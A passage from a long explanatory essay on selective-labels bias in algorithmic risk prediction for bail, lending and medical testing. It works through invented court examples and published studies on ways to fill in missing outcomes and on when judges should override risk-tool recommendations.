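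In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have equal numbers of defendants, all with the same arrest record. In the heavily policed one, 20% later commit a crime and police arrest 60% of those people, so 12% are rearrested. In the lightly policed one, 30% commit a crime and police arrest 20% of them, so 6% are rearrested. The lower crime rate in the heavily policed area is plausible because defendants there need fewer offences to build up the same arrest record. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input predicts arrests better, but it scores the safer group as twice as risky. A model without that input gives everyone 9%. Both models understate crime, but the one without neighbourhood is closer to the true crime rates, with an average squared error of 0.028 compared with 0.032.

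A developer should leave out an extra feature if, among people alike in every other feature the model uses, it goes with a higher measured outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse. The same holds if the feature predicts the measured outcome but is unrelated to the true one. The proof covers models in which the feature has a linear effect. If the measured outcome differs from the true one only by random noise, more information generally helps, as developers usually assume.

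Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated the condition with 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Nobody can observe true offending, so they simulated it under different assumptions. Whenever they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than similar people arrested elsewhere, a model with only age and past arrests predicted offending better than one that also had the area's level of policing. A health-care example needed less simulation. The measured outcome was future medical spending, and the true outcome was medical need, defined as at least three chronic diseases in the following year. A model with 128 measures of current health found more high-need patients than one with 150 features that included past spending and demographics. This held for every size of care programme they tried, although the data were an artificial copy of the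 original patient records.

When a court uses family presence to predict missed court dates, there is little room for this kind of bias, because courts record those directly. The bias is more of a concern with rearrest. If the relatives who can attend a hearing at short notice mostly live in lightly policed areas, their presence might predict fewer arrests without predicting fewer crimes. A model trained with the new column would then rate defendants as lower risk because of where their families live.

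### Approving some refused cases at random

A lottery can supply the missing outcomes even if no one knows what the judges noticed. Suppose the invented court releases 50 of the 600 detained young defendants at random, and 25 fail. Each of the 50 stands for 12 people, so their failures count as 300, and the estimated failure rate for all 1,000 is 32%. These weights are valid because the lottery gave each detained person the same chance of release. Reweighting failed earlier because the judges had given these people no chance of release.

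Fifty releases are enough to rule out 5%, since the 95% interval for the average runs from about 24% to 40%. Releasing 200 people would narrow the interval to about 28% to 36%, but would lead to about 100 failures instead of 25. The experiment doesn't require detaining anyone who would otherwise be released. If each person would otherwise have spent two months in jail, which was the New York average, the 50 releases would prevent up to 100 months of detention.

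In lending, approving some refused applicants at random mostly costs money, and the lender can budget for it. A hypothetical lender that refuses 10,000 applicants could approve 200 of them at random for loans of $1,000. If 40 default and repay nothing, the lender loses $40,000 and learns that the default rate among refused applicants is roughly 14% to 26%. Borrowers can be harmed too, because a default may damage their credit for years.

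A lender loses less money by approving people just below the cutoff than people far below it, because fewer of them are likely to default. But their outcomes cannot support a prediction for applicants far below the cutoff. A lender can give everyone some chance of approval, with a larger chance near the cutoff, as long as it records each person's chance so that the outcomes can be weighted later. Researchers in online learning study how to choose such approvals over time so that what the lender learns justifies the losses.

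Bail is a harder case because a released defendant can harm someone who never agreed to the lottery, and the judge had already decided that release was too risky. A court could more easily defend a lottery among people who face minor charges, where the main danger is a missed court date, but the results would then apply only to such people. Extra help, such as reminders or transport, would make the releases safer, but the data would then show how people behave with that help.

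The strongest argument for allowing some randomness is that defendants already face it. Where courts assign judges by rota, some defendants go to jail because they were assigned a strict judge rather than a lenient one. If a court released some defendants by lottery, the randomness would at least be open, and the court could choose which risks it was willing to take.

### Using an outcome that exists for everyone

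Hospitals often have later information about patients whom doctors chose not to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used such information to study testing for heart attack. A test result exists only if a doctor orders the test, and a doctor may have a good reason not to, since a physical examination can reveal things missing from the data. The researchers therefore checked whether untested patients with a high predicted risk later had serious heart problems or died.

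Many untested patients did go on to have such events. In slides by Obermeyer, published by the hospital research group MPOG (2023), the rate among untested patients reached 15.6% within 30 days, against a clinical threshold of 2%. According to the slides, this rate excludes frail patients and those with a heart problem that doctors had diagnosed in the emergency room. Doctors also tested many low-risk patients who did not benefit. Mullainathan and Obermeyer then compared shifts of doctors that tested more with shifts that tested less. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during the shifts that tested more did better, which is hard to explain if doctors had good unrecorded reasons to leave such patients untested.

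*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026), a later study, shows what can happen when developers train only on tested patients. The researchers trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. The models predicted which patients would receive a stent or bypass within 10 days, with an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients. Among patients for whom doctors had ordered neither a catheter examination nor a stress test, the models' AUC for major heart events within 30 days was only 0.381 to 0.478. This is worse than guessing, so the models tended to rank these patients in the wrong order.

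In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG have a disease that an ECG can't detect. Doctors notice worrying symptoms and examine 40 of the 50, along with 60 of the other 950. Of the 100 examined patients, 40% have the disease, compared with about 1% of the 900 others. If doctors examine nearly everyone with an alarming ECG and find disease in 30%, a model trained on examined patients will rate patients with a normal ECG as higher risk than patients with an alarming one. The error goes in the opposite direction in the family example, because judges released young people when something unrecorded looked reassuring. In both cases, the model's estimate for a recorded feature reflects what the expert learned from something else.

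Schubert and colleagues also trained models on 19,955 ECGs from a Chinese hospital where every patient had the catheter examination. Models for types of heart attack visible on an ECG still had an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709 on the untested emergency patients. A model for unstable angina, which can occur without a change in the ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Developers who can choose between outcomes should therefore prefer one that the model's inputs can reveal.

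The 30-day outcome is imperfect, because a missed diagnosis does not always lead to a major event and such events have other causes. But random error in the outcome would tend to pull the AUC towards 0.5, not well below it, so the evidence that the models had learned something misleading is fairly strong.

Lenders may be able to use defaults on other loans in the same way, but bail courts have few such substitutes.

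### Imposing outside knowledge

Sometimes the average for a whole population is available from another source. If the invented court somehow learned that 32% of young defendants would fail if all went free, it could work out the rate for the 600. Released defendants who failed make up 2% of the 1,000, so the detained must account for the other 30 points:

(32% − 2%) / 60% = 50%

An error in the average produces a larger error in the detained group's rate. If the court believed the average was 29%, it would calculate a rate of 45% for the detained group, and if it believed the average was 35%, it would calculate 55%. The court would also need a credible source for the average, such as a period when it released almost everyone or a similar court that still does. The calculation gives only one rate for all 600 detained defendants, and without a column for family presence, the model would still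 give 32% to every young defendant, including the 400 whose families came.

Reliable averages are easier to find in medicine, where public health agencies estimate how common diseases are. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses data on 54,746 women aged up to 45 from UK Biobank, a large health study. About 51% had a mammogram in the next ten years, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those women. The researchers fixed the overall cancer rate at 2%, based on national statistics. The subtraction from the court example then gives a rate of about 1% for women who had no mammogram.

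Their model gives each woman a risk that depends on seven recorded features and an unrecorded factor, and it assumes that a higher risk makes a mammogram more likely. It also assumes that some features, such as height, influence who has a mammogram only through their effect on risk. The researchers call this an expertise constraint because it assumes doctors and patients are mostly sensible about who needs a test. They did not apply it to age, race, deprivation or genetic risk, which can affect testing for other reasons.

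Without the fixed average, the model predicted that breast cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. Younger women in the UK rarely have mammograms unless something suggests a problem, so those who did were at unusually high risk for their age. This age pattern was misleading for much the same reason as in the invented court, where the young defendants with outcomes were unusually safe. With the fixed average, the model learned a more accurate trend.

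The researchers could partly test the predictions for women who had no mammogram, because some attended a later visit. Among these women, 4.1% of those in the fifth with the highest predicted risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The AUC was 0.63, the same as among women who did have a mammogram and similar to that of established risk models. The model had no data on family history, but women in the top fifth of its estimate of the unrecorded factor were about twice as likely to have a family history of breast cancer as those in the bottom fifth. This is better evidence than most methods for selective labels have, even though women who return may differ from those who don't.

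The expertise constraint would be harder to defend for bail decisions. It requires a feature that affects release only through risk, but judges may also consider the harm that detention would do, and the Mecklenburg photographs suggest that judges react too strongly to appearance.

### Learning from agreement among experts

When experts almost always refuse a certain kind of case, a developer can treat their refusal as the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes first training a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model predicts a chance of approval below a small limit, such as 5%, the developer fills in the outcome that the experts seem to expect. For other cases, the developer uses the real outcome where there is one and otherwise leaves the case out of the training data.

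De-Arteaga and her co-authors tried this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables each. Staff decided which calls to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child was living away from home within two years. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* reports that the extra labels lowered the predicted risk for calls that staff would almost certainly dismiss. They did not change overall accuracy, probably because few calls were such clear dismissals. The method helped in a partly artificial version of the data, but the researchers had set its outcomes so that confident dismissals were always correct.

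The method can go wrong in two ways in the invented court. Without a family column, young defendants appear to have a 40% chance of release, far above the limit, so the method adds no labels and the prediction stays at 5%. With a family column, the chance of release for those who come alone is zero, so the developer labels all 600 as failures. The average becomes 62%, and the model predicts certain failure for 300 people who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble.

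The model would make the same predictions if the judges were completely mistaken. Suppose young people who come alone fail at only 5%, like the others, but the judges all believe the rate is higher. The court's records would not change, since these people would still have no outcomes, and the model's predictions would reproduce the false belief. Agreement among experts is reassuring only if they had some way to discover their mistakes, and judges rarely learn how the people they detained would have behaved.

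*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, presents a method that can estimate agreement among experts even when cases do not reach them at random. The method worked in simulations that included some forms of shared bias, but the researchers warn that learning from agreement "may not always be desirable".

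Asking experts for probabilities avoids all-or-nothing labels. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients in hospital after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another fatal condition had intervened, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The researchers then trained a model on both the real outcomes and the estimates, with an adjustable weight on the estimates.

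Fitting the experts' estimates more closely generally made the model less accurate on patients with real outcomes. Models with similar AUCs on those patients could also give quite different predictions for the rest. An ordinary test measures accuracy only on patients with real outcomes, so it would not reveal these differences, and a developer can't use it to decide how much to trust the experts.

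In the invented court, experts could correct the model exactly by estimating a 50% failure rate for young people who come alone, but they would need to know who had come alone. An expert who reads only the court file is missing the same information as the model and could easily give the same wrong answer.

### Using differences among decision-makers

Assigning cases to lenient and strict judges can partly substitute for a lottery. In the invented court, the original judges release 40% of young defendants and the second group of judges releases 52%, so the second group's cases provide outcomes for people whom the original judges would have detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* offers two ways to train a model on such data.

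One produces a single estimate by dividing the difference in failures between judges by the difference in release rates. Per 100 cases, the second group has 8 failures and the original judges have 2:

(8% − 2%) / (52% − 40%) = 50%

The true average is 32%. The calculation instead gives the failure rate of the people on whom the judges disagree, all of whom came alone. It would give the average for everyone only if the cases on which judges disagree were, on average, as risky as other cases with the same recorded features. The researchers consider this assumption too strong for many real settings.

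The other method is to train the model on the bounds, which are 8% to 56% for these defendants, to minimise the worst-case error. When the bounds include 50%, this method favours whichever yes-or-no prediction is closer to their midpoint, and it gives unclear cases less weight in training. The midpoint here is 32%, so the model would predict that young defendants succeed. This treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a failure is four times as bad as a needless detention, the same bounds lead to detaining them all, as in the earlier calculation.

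In the home-loan test with invented loan officers, both methods improved on ordinary training, and the improvement grew as the officers relied more on unrecorded information. The method based on bounds did better than the one based on a single estimate, even when the assumption behind the single estimate was true. The researchers suggest that this is because the single estimate depends on a ratio that is often hard to estimate, while the bounds need only simpler averages and tend to be more stable.

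When there are many judges and some release nearly everyone, a developer can extrapolate to what would happen if every defendant were released. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses this approach to train a model instead of only measuring average risk. The model is linear, meaning it adds up a fixed number of points for each feature. Training it doesn't require an outcome for every person, only the share of all defendants who would fail if released and, for each feature, the share who both have that feature and would fail. Each of these shares is estimated by extrapolating from lenient judges.

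*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses data on 567,687 New York City cases and 265 judges, some of whom released 85% of defendants or more. In the manuscript version, correcting only for the missing outcomes reduced the mean squared error by about 12.5%, from 0.24 to about 0.21. Their earlier work suggests an average risk of about 39%. By that estimate, giving every defendant the same 39% score would also produce an error of about 0.24, so the model trained only on released defendants was barely better than that.

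The gain is less certain than it looks because detained defendants have no outcomes, so the researchers had to calculate the error from the same extrapolated figures they used to train the corrected model. If the extrapolation is wrong, both the model and its measured accuracy will be wrong in the same direction.

Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the ordinary model scored Black defendants about 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants, and the correction left this gap about the same. To remove the gap, the researchers adjusted each feature for the racial difference that remained among people with the same potential for misconduct. The adjusted model's error was still 12.1% lower than the ordinary model's. Because the adjustment uses race explicitly, its legal status is unclear.

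### Matching the repair to the situation

Several of these methods work better together. For example, releasing some defendants by lottery is more informative if a clerk also records whether family was present, and an outside estimate of the average outcome can show whether an extrapolation is plausible.

| Repair | Situation it suits | What it relies on | Estimate for young defendants in the invented court |
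|---|---|---|---|
| Record the missing feature | Staff can identify it, and decision-makers approve some people of every kind | An outcome measure without serious bias | 5% with family; no estimate for those alone unless judges release some |
| Approve some refused cases at random | Mistakes cost money or cause limited harm | A lottery that staff do not override | About 32%, with 25 extra failures |
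| Use an outcome that exists for everyone | Hospitals with follow-up data; lenders that can see other loans | An outcome that means the same for both groups | None, because jail prevents the conduct |
| Impose a known average | Diseases with good public statistics | An average from a comparable population | 32%, if the court can find it |
| Use agreement among experts | The law requires refusal, or experts learn from their mistakes | Experts who are right when they agree | 5% without a family column, 62% with one |
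| Use differences among decision-makers | Many comparable caseloads, with some release rates near 100% | As-good-as-random assignment, and a further assumption for a single number | Between 8% and 56%; single estimates of 32%, 50% or 57%, depending on the assumption |

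## Choosing how much the model may decide

Even after several repairs, the invented court may know only that between 8% and 56% of its young defendants would fail if released. It can still use a model if it limits the model to decisions for which it has evidence. The model could warn judges about risky releases, recommend release for certain kinds of defendants, recommend a decision in every case, or decide without a judge.

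### Four roles for the model

A model that only issues warnings needs the least evidence. It scores people whom a judge is about to release, and the court has outcomes for people like them, so contraction can test it. A false warning may lead a judge to detain someone who would have caused no trouble, but the model cannot free anyone whom the judge would have held. In the invented court, judges would get no warnings about the 400 young defendants with family present, and twenty people would fail, as before. Judges would still detain the 600 young defendants who came alone, including 300 who would not have failed if released.

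This protection disappears if judges find the absence of a warning reassuring. A judge who hesitates over a young defendant, sees no warning and releases him has treated the lack of a warning as a recommendation to release. The screen should therefore stay blank below the warning threshold instead of showing a low score, and judges should be taught that a blank screen gives no information about people they usually detain.

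A court that wants to detain fewer people can let the model recommend release for groups that past judges often released. For each narrow group, the court needs to count how many people judges released and how many of those failed. These counts give the no-assumption upper bound, and the court can limit recommendations to groups where this worst case is acceptable. A group with a 95% release rate and a 10% failure rate has a worst case of 14.5%. In the invented court, the lenient judge releases 90% of older defendants, and the worst case for that group is 28%. The worst case for young defendants is 62%, so the model would make no recommendation about them.

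The worst case is an average for the whole group, so everyone the policy newly releases could still fail. Among 100 older defendants, that would add at most 10 failures. The benefit is also limited, because judges already release most older defendants. This role helps mainly where strict judges detain people whom their colleagues would release.

Most tools in criminal justice turn a prediction into a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. If the tool makes a recommendation in every case, the court needs a credible risk estimate even for people whom judges never release. It also needs to know how judges respond to the recommendations, because they may follow wrong ones and reject right ones.

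Letting a model decide alone requires all the evidence about risk, preferably from a lottery or from judges who release nearly everyone. The court must also have reason to believe that judges' own information would not improve the decisions, and defendants need a way to correct wrong entries in their records, because nobody else would catch the model's errors.

| Role | Evidence the court needs | Errors the role permits | Young defendants in the invented court |
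|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about risky releases | Contraction against stricter judges | Needless detention after a false warning | 20 fail, 300 needlessly in jail |
| Recommend release for kinds of people often released | Release and failure counts for narrow groups | A limited number of extra failures | No recommendation, so 20 fail and 300 are needlessly in jail |
| Recommend in every case, with human override | Risk estimates for everyone, and a study of overrides | Wrong recommendations that judges follow, and right ones that they reject | 20 to 320 fail, 300 to 0 are needlessly in jail |
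| Decide alone | Risk estimates for everyone, and evidence that judges add nothing useful | All of the model's errors | 320 fail, nobody is in jail |

### Overrides in the invented court

Suppose the invented court adopts the uncorrected model, which scores every young defendant at 5% and recommends releasing all 1,000. Judges agree with releasing the 400 whose families came, so the outcome depends on how the court handles the other 600.

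| How often judges follow the tool when family is absent | Failures | People needlessly in jail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 300 |
| In half of the cases, regardless of risk | 170 | 150 |
| Always | 320 | 0 |

Releasing 100 more people on the tool's advice adds 50 failures. If the court counted a failure and a needless detention as equally bad, every row would have the same total harm, because half of this group would fail if released. If a failure is four times as bad, as in the earlier example, the total harm is 380 when judges always override the tool, 830 when they follow it half the time, and 1,280 when they always follow it.

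A judge who understands the family cue perfectly can still make the wrong decision if she misunderstands the score. The true average risk of failure for young defendants is 32%, and learning that one came alone should raise the estimate to 50%, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.1. The tool's score of 5% describes only young defendants whom earlier judges had already screened for family support. If she takes it as the average for all young defendants and multiplies its odds by 2.1, she gets about 10%. With a limit of 20%, she then releases someone whose true risk is 50%.

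She would also go wrong when family is present. The 5% already reflects the good news, so lowering it again would give about 0.6%.

The right adjustment depends on how the developer built the score. If a lottery has corrected the average to 32%, the judge should adjust it for family presence. If the model already includes family presence, she should not adjust for it again. If the score comes from released defendants alone, no simple adjustment is safe, and the sheet should make that clear. It could state that judges released 40% of young defendants and that 5% of those released failed. She could then see that the 5% figure leaves out most young defendants.

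### When a person should depart from the model

In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term "override problem" for the question of when a person should follow an algorithm. They describe the algorithm's data set as "longer", because it has far more cases than any judge can remember, and the judge's as "wider", because it has more facts about the person in the room.

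Ludwig and Mullainathan describe two extreme possibilities for cases where a judge and an algorithm disagree. In one, the judge makes good use of facts the algorithm lacks, and an algorithm that had those facts would always have matched the judge's decision. In the other, the judge draws the wrong conclusion from the extra facts, and an algorithm that had them would still differ from the judge. The same override policy would be right in one court and harmful in the other, so they reject the common assumption that a good system is one in which people follow the algorithm as often as possible.

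Ludwig and Mullainathan think that people and algorithms can learn to work together. They cite a medical study in which Tschandl and colleagues tested several ways of presenting an algorithm's output and found a combination of doctor and algorithm that diagnosed better than either alone. There has been less success in criminal justice. Ludwig and Mullainathan also cite courts where decisions returned to their old pattern within a few years of a tool's introduction.

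Judges' willingness to follow a tool depends on more than how accurate they think it is. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges already knew whether an algorithm had classed a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it gave judges no new information about anyone's risk. The economist Alex Albright compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, who got the recommendation, with defendants just above it, who did not. McKay reports that lenient decisions rose by 50% just below the line and did not change just above it. Albright's paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, puts the increase for such marginal cases at 30–40%.

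Albright's explanation is that the law moved some of the blame for a bad release from the judge to the legislature. Judges' incentives normally favor detention, because people can see when a released defendant commits a crime but can't see that a detained one would have behaved well. A recommendation may correct that imbalance, which is an argument for having one. But in the invented court, the same relief from blame would push judges from the first row of the override table towards the last. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* makes a similar point about tools that advise caution. If a judge sees the recommendation as the default, departing from it has a downside of its own, even when the judge has good information.

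### How 62 judges used their discretion

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which analysed 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk assessment tool gave the judges a recommendation and two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and in 54% of those where it recommended detention.

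An override may mean only that a judge prefers to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did. To set such preferences aside, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores:

effect of discretion = judge's failure rate among released defendants − tool's failure rate at the same release rate

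The researchers estimated the tool's rate despite the missing outcomes by extrapolating from lenient judges, as Dobbie had done in his earlier work on racial discrimination in New York.

On average, discretion raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a rule that released the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues published a journal version in 2025 with the same main results.

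The surprising finding about random release comes from two other numbers. Among defendants whom judges released, 15.9% failed. The researchers estimate that if judges had released everyone, 14.7% would have. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies a failure rate of about 9% among the people they detained. These judges were apparently detaining the safer defendants, the reverse of what happens in the invented court. But the 9% is very uncertain, because the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, which becomes about 6 points when the whole error falls on the 17% who were detained.

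The main result also depends on the extrapolation. If the researchers had instead assumed that none or all of the detained defendants would fail, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They therefore tried a more cautious version, which extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and uses bounds for the rest. In that version, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

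The size of the successful minority is less certain. Its standard error is about 6 points, so it could be close to zero or as large as a fifth. There is good evidence that judges differ in skill, however, because the differences between them persisted in a way that luck alone would not explain. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose earlier record predicted a failure rate 1 point worse relative to the tool was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half.

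To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They counted judges as high-skill if they had less than a 90% estimated chance of doing worse than the tool, so the group can include judges who probably did worse than it. Both groups used the recorded features in much the same way and overrode the tool about equally often, so they seem to have differed in how they used other information. High-skill judges did better than a model trained to imitate their decisions from recorded features alone, while low-skill judges did worse than the model trained on their decisions.

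In a survey, the judges ranked what mattered when they set money bail. High-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while low-skill judges gave more to demographic factors, including race. Survey answers may not match behaviour, but these are consistent with the court records, which show that low-skill judges used money bail more and high-skill judges more often required treatment or counselling. Low-skill judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address.

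After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges also became less likely to release unrelated defendants. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points. High-skill judges showed no such drop.

This study provides little evidence about the effect of families in courtrooms, because the judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing. Defendants appeared by video from jail, prosecutors almost never attended, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The judges' extra information came mostly from other material in the report, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and an officer's notes about mental illness or threats. In a court where judges watch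 and question defendants in person, discretion might produce better results, or the judges might only have more irrelevant things to react to.

### Wrong scores and a randomised trial

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports evidence more favourable to human judgment, from Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline. The county had given hotline staff a risk score, but a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

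The study is good evidence that people can catch a faulty score when they have other information about the case, but weaker evidence that they would catch the invented court's error. A worker who knows the records may notice that a miscalculated score conflicts with them. The 5% figure for young defendants agrees with every record the court has, so checking it against those records would not reveal the error.

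*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score, in some cases and not in others. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later conduct. Random allocation makes the two sets of cases comparable, so the trial shows more directly than most studies can what changes when a court introduces a score. It does not show how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and a different judge might have given the score more attention.

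### New York's 2019 release assessment

New York City is a large-scale example of using a tool that makes a recommendation in every case. Its current tool replaced a six-item checklist in November 2019, after a five-year process that cost $2.7 million, according to Ramey's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* (2020). Two research groups, Luminosity and Crime Lab New York, worked on it separately at first. Luminosity built 72 models and narrowed them to three. The groups then compared their conclusions, found them strikingly similar, and developed the final version together.

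A Crime Lab researcher told Ramey that the old question about whether the defendant expected someone at the arraignment did not predict anything. That is probably why the new sheet omits it, although the finding is based only on released defendants.

The developers also tried leaving out arrests for fare evasion and low-level marijuana offences, which slightly reduced both the racial disparity in the tool's results and its accuracy. Judges objected that the city was skewing the results for policy reasons, and the developers put those arrests back. Judges' trust in a tool apparently depends partly on whether they see it as evidence or as policy.

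*CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Fox and Peterson, 2020) describes a scoring system in which everyone starts with 25 points and can lose points on eight factors, six from the criminal record and two from community ties. High scores bring a recommendation of release on recognizance (a promise to return, without bail or supervision). Low scores bring a recommendation against it, and some people charged with felonies fall into a middle category in which the judge should consider all options. In the first few months, 97.7% of released people with 25 points had attended every court date so far, compared with 36.1% of those with 0 to 3 points.

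The old tool had recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan, whose research centre helped to build the new one. The new tool recommended release for 83.9% and 83.5%. Judges then released 69.4% of Black defendants and 72.0% of white defendants on recognizance, so a small racial gap reappeared in the judges' decisions.

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) gives the fullest account of later years. This Data Collaborative for Justice study covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023.

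| | November 2019 to March 2020 | 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the tool recommended release on recognizance | 85% | 88% |
| Judges did so, misdemeanours | 89% | 83% |
| Judges did so, non-violent felonies | 67% | 51% |
| Judges did so, violent felonies | 44% | 30% |

The last three rows show how often judges released people on recognizance when the tool recommended it. The drop between the two periods doesn't reliably measure declining trust, because New York's bail reform took effect in January 2020 and the pandemic began soon afterwards.

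Judges' decisions varied by borough and by the defendant's race. For non-violent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed a release recommendation 72% of the time, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. For violent felonies, judges followed it for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. After the researchers adjusted for differences in charges, criminal history, housing and other factors, a gap of 9 percentage points remained between white and Black defendants.

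Goh and colleagues argue that much of the original 17-point gap comes from judges giving too much weight to past warrants, convictions and unstable housing, which the tool's score already includes. If so, judges are counting the same facts twice, and the adjustment hides part of the problem. The remaining 9 points could reflect bias, or details the researchers lacked, such as the specific charge. Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026) covers newer work from the same group, which again found racial disparities, now across the bail system as a whole.

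The study's strongest claim is that judges' extra caution has no statistical justification. Goh and colleagues cite a check of the tool on cases from 2022 and 2023. Among released people charged with a violent felony for whom the tool had recommended release, 92% attended every court date. But judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of such cases in the years the study covers. If all of those people stayed in jail, the share of the whole group who would miss a date if released could be anywhere from about 5% to 46%. Some of them posted bail, so the true range is narrower, and a rate near the top seems very unlikely. Still, the 92% covers only people whom judges were willing to release, so it isn't enough by itself to show that judges were wrong about the others.

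Comparing boroughs could help show whether some judges are too cautious. If Bronx judges release many more people with the same scores and charges than judges elsewhere do, and those people attend court about as often, the caution elsewhere is hard to defend. Goh and colleagues had data on decisions but not on attendance. The comparison would also be rough, because defendants in different boroughs may differ in other ways.

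The study also cannot establish whether judges used the tool at all. A judge who never looked at the sheet would still agree with it in many cases. The tool predicts only court attendance, and some disagreements may have little to do with that. New York law directs judges to choose the conditions needed to secure a defendant's return, but it also lists factors they must consider, which since 2022 have included any history of using or possessing firearms. In violent felony cases involving firearms or other weapons, judges followed only 11% of release recommendations.

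In one of Ramey's examples, prosecutors asked for $15,000 bail for a man accused of choking his former girlfriend, but he had a perfect score of 25. An earlier conviction for assaulting the same woman did not count against him because it was more than a dozen years old. The judge released him, he returned to court, and the case was dismissed. The score correctly predicted that he would return, but a judge could reasonably have been considering something else, such as whether he would hurt the woman again.

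### Rules for overriding

The case for unrestricted discretion is weak. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly made the tool's decisions worse, and New York's judges treated similar defendants differently depending on the borough and, apparently, on race. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an older study in which New Jersey judges predicted whether 960 defendants would reoffend. When the predictions were compared with what had happened twenty years later, the correlation was about 0.2. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that unrecorded influences on New York's judges were mostly noise.

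But abolishing overrides would be a mistake wherever the model has the same flaw as the one in the invented court. None of these studies tested a group that judges almost always detained because of something they saw in court. For such a group, the judges' refusal to release may be the only protection. A court can restrict discretion without giving up that protection.

Judges should normally override the recommendation only for a reason the score leaves out. A prior warrant is not such a reason if the score already counts it. To apply this rule, judges need a list of the model's inputs beside the recommendation. If an input is wrong, staff should correct it and recalculate the score, so the judge doesn't have to guess how much the error affects it.

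The reason should also be plausibly related to the outcome the law allows the judge to consider. "Nobody came with him" might qualify, and so might an untreated mental illness that makes it hard to keep appointments, but news about a different defendant would not. The court should treat even plausible reasons as hypotheses, since a relative may be absent only because of a work shift.

How much a judge has to explain should depend on the evidence behind the score. A judge who wants to detain someone should have to explain why if past judges released 95% of similar people. If they released only 40%, the tool should make no recommendation unless the court has found some other way to fill in the missing outcomes for those who were detained.

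A court should treat disagreement about risk separately from disagreement about policy. A judge who accepts that a defendant has a 10% chance of missing court, but considers that too high for release, is objecting to the release threshold. The court should set one threshold for all its judges, because otherwise a defendant's freedom will depend on which judge hears the case.

The mid-Atlantic study does not yet support giving more freedom to the judges with the best records, because most of its estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show which judges are best. Years of experience didn't predict skill either. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but a group difference is a poor basis for restricting any one judge. Giving each judge feedback is a more promising use of such data, and it requires the court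 to log overrides and the reasons for them.

The court sees whether a person fails only if that person is released. It gets feedback when a judge overrides a recommendation to detain, but not when a judge overrides a recommendation to release and the person stays in jail, so an unsound reason for detention can go undetected for years. Where the charges are minor, the court could test such reasons by releasing some of these defendants by lottery.

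## Monitoring the model after deployment

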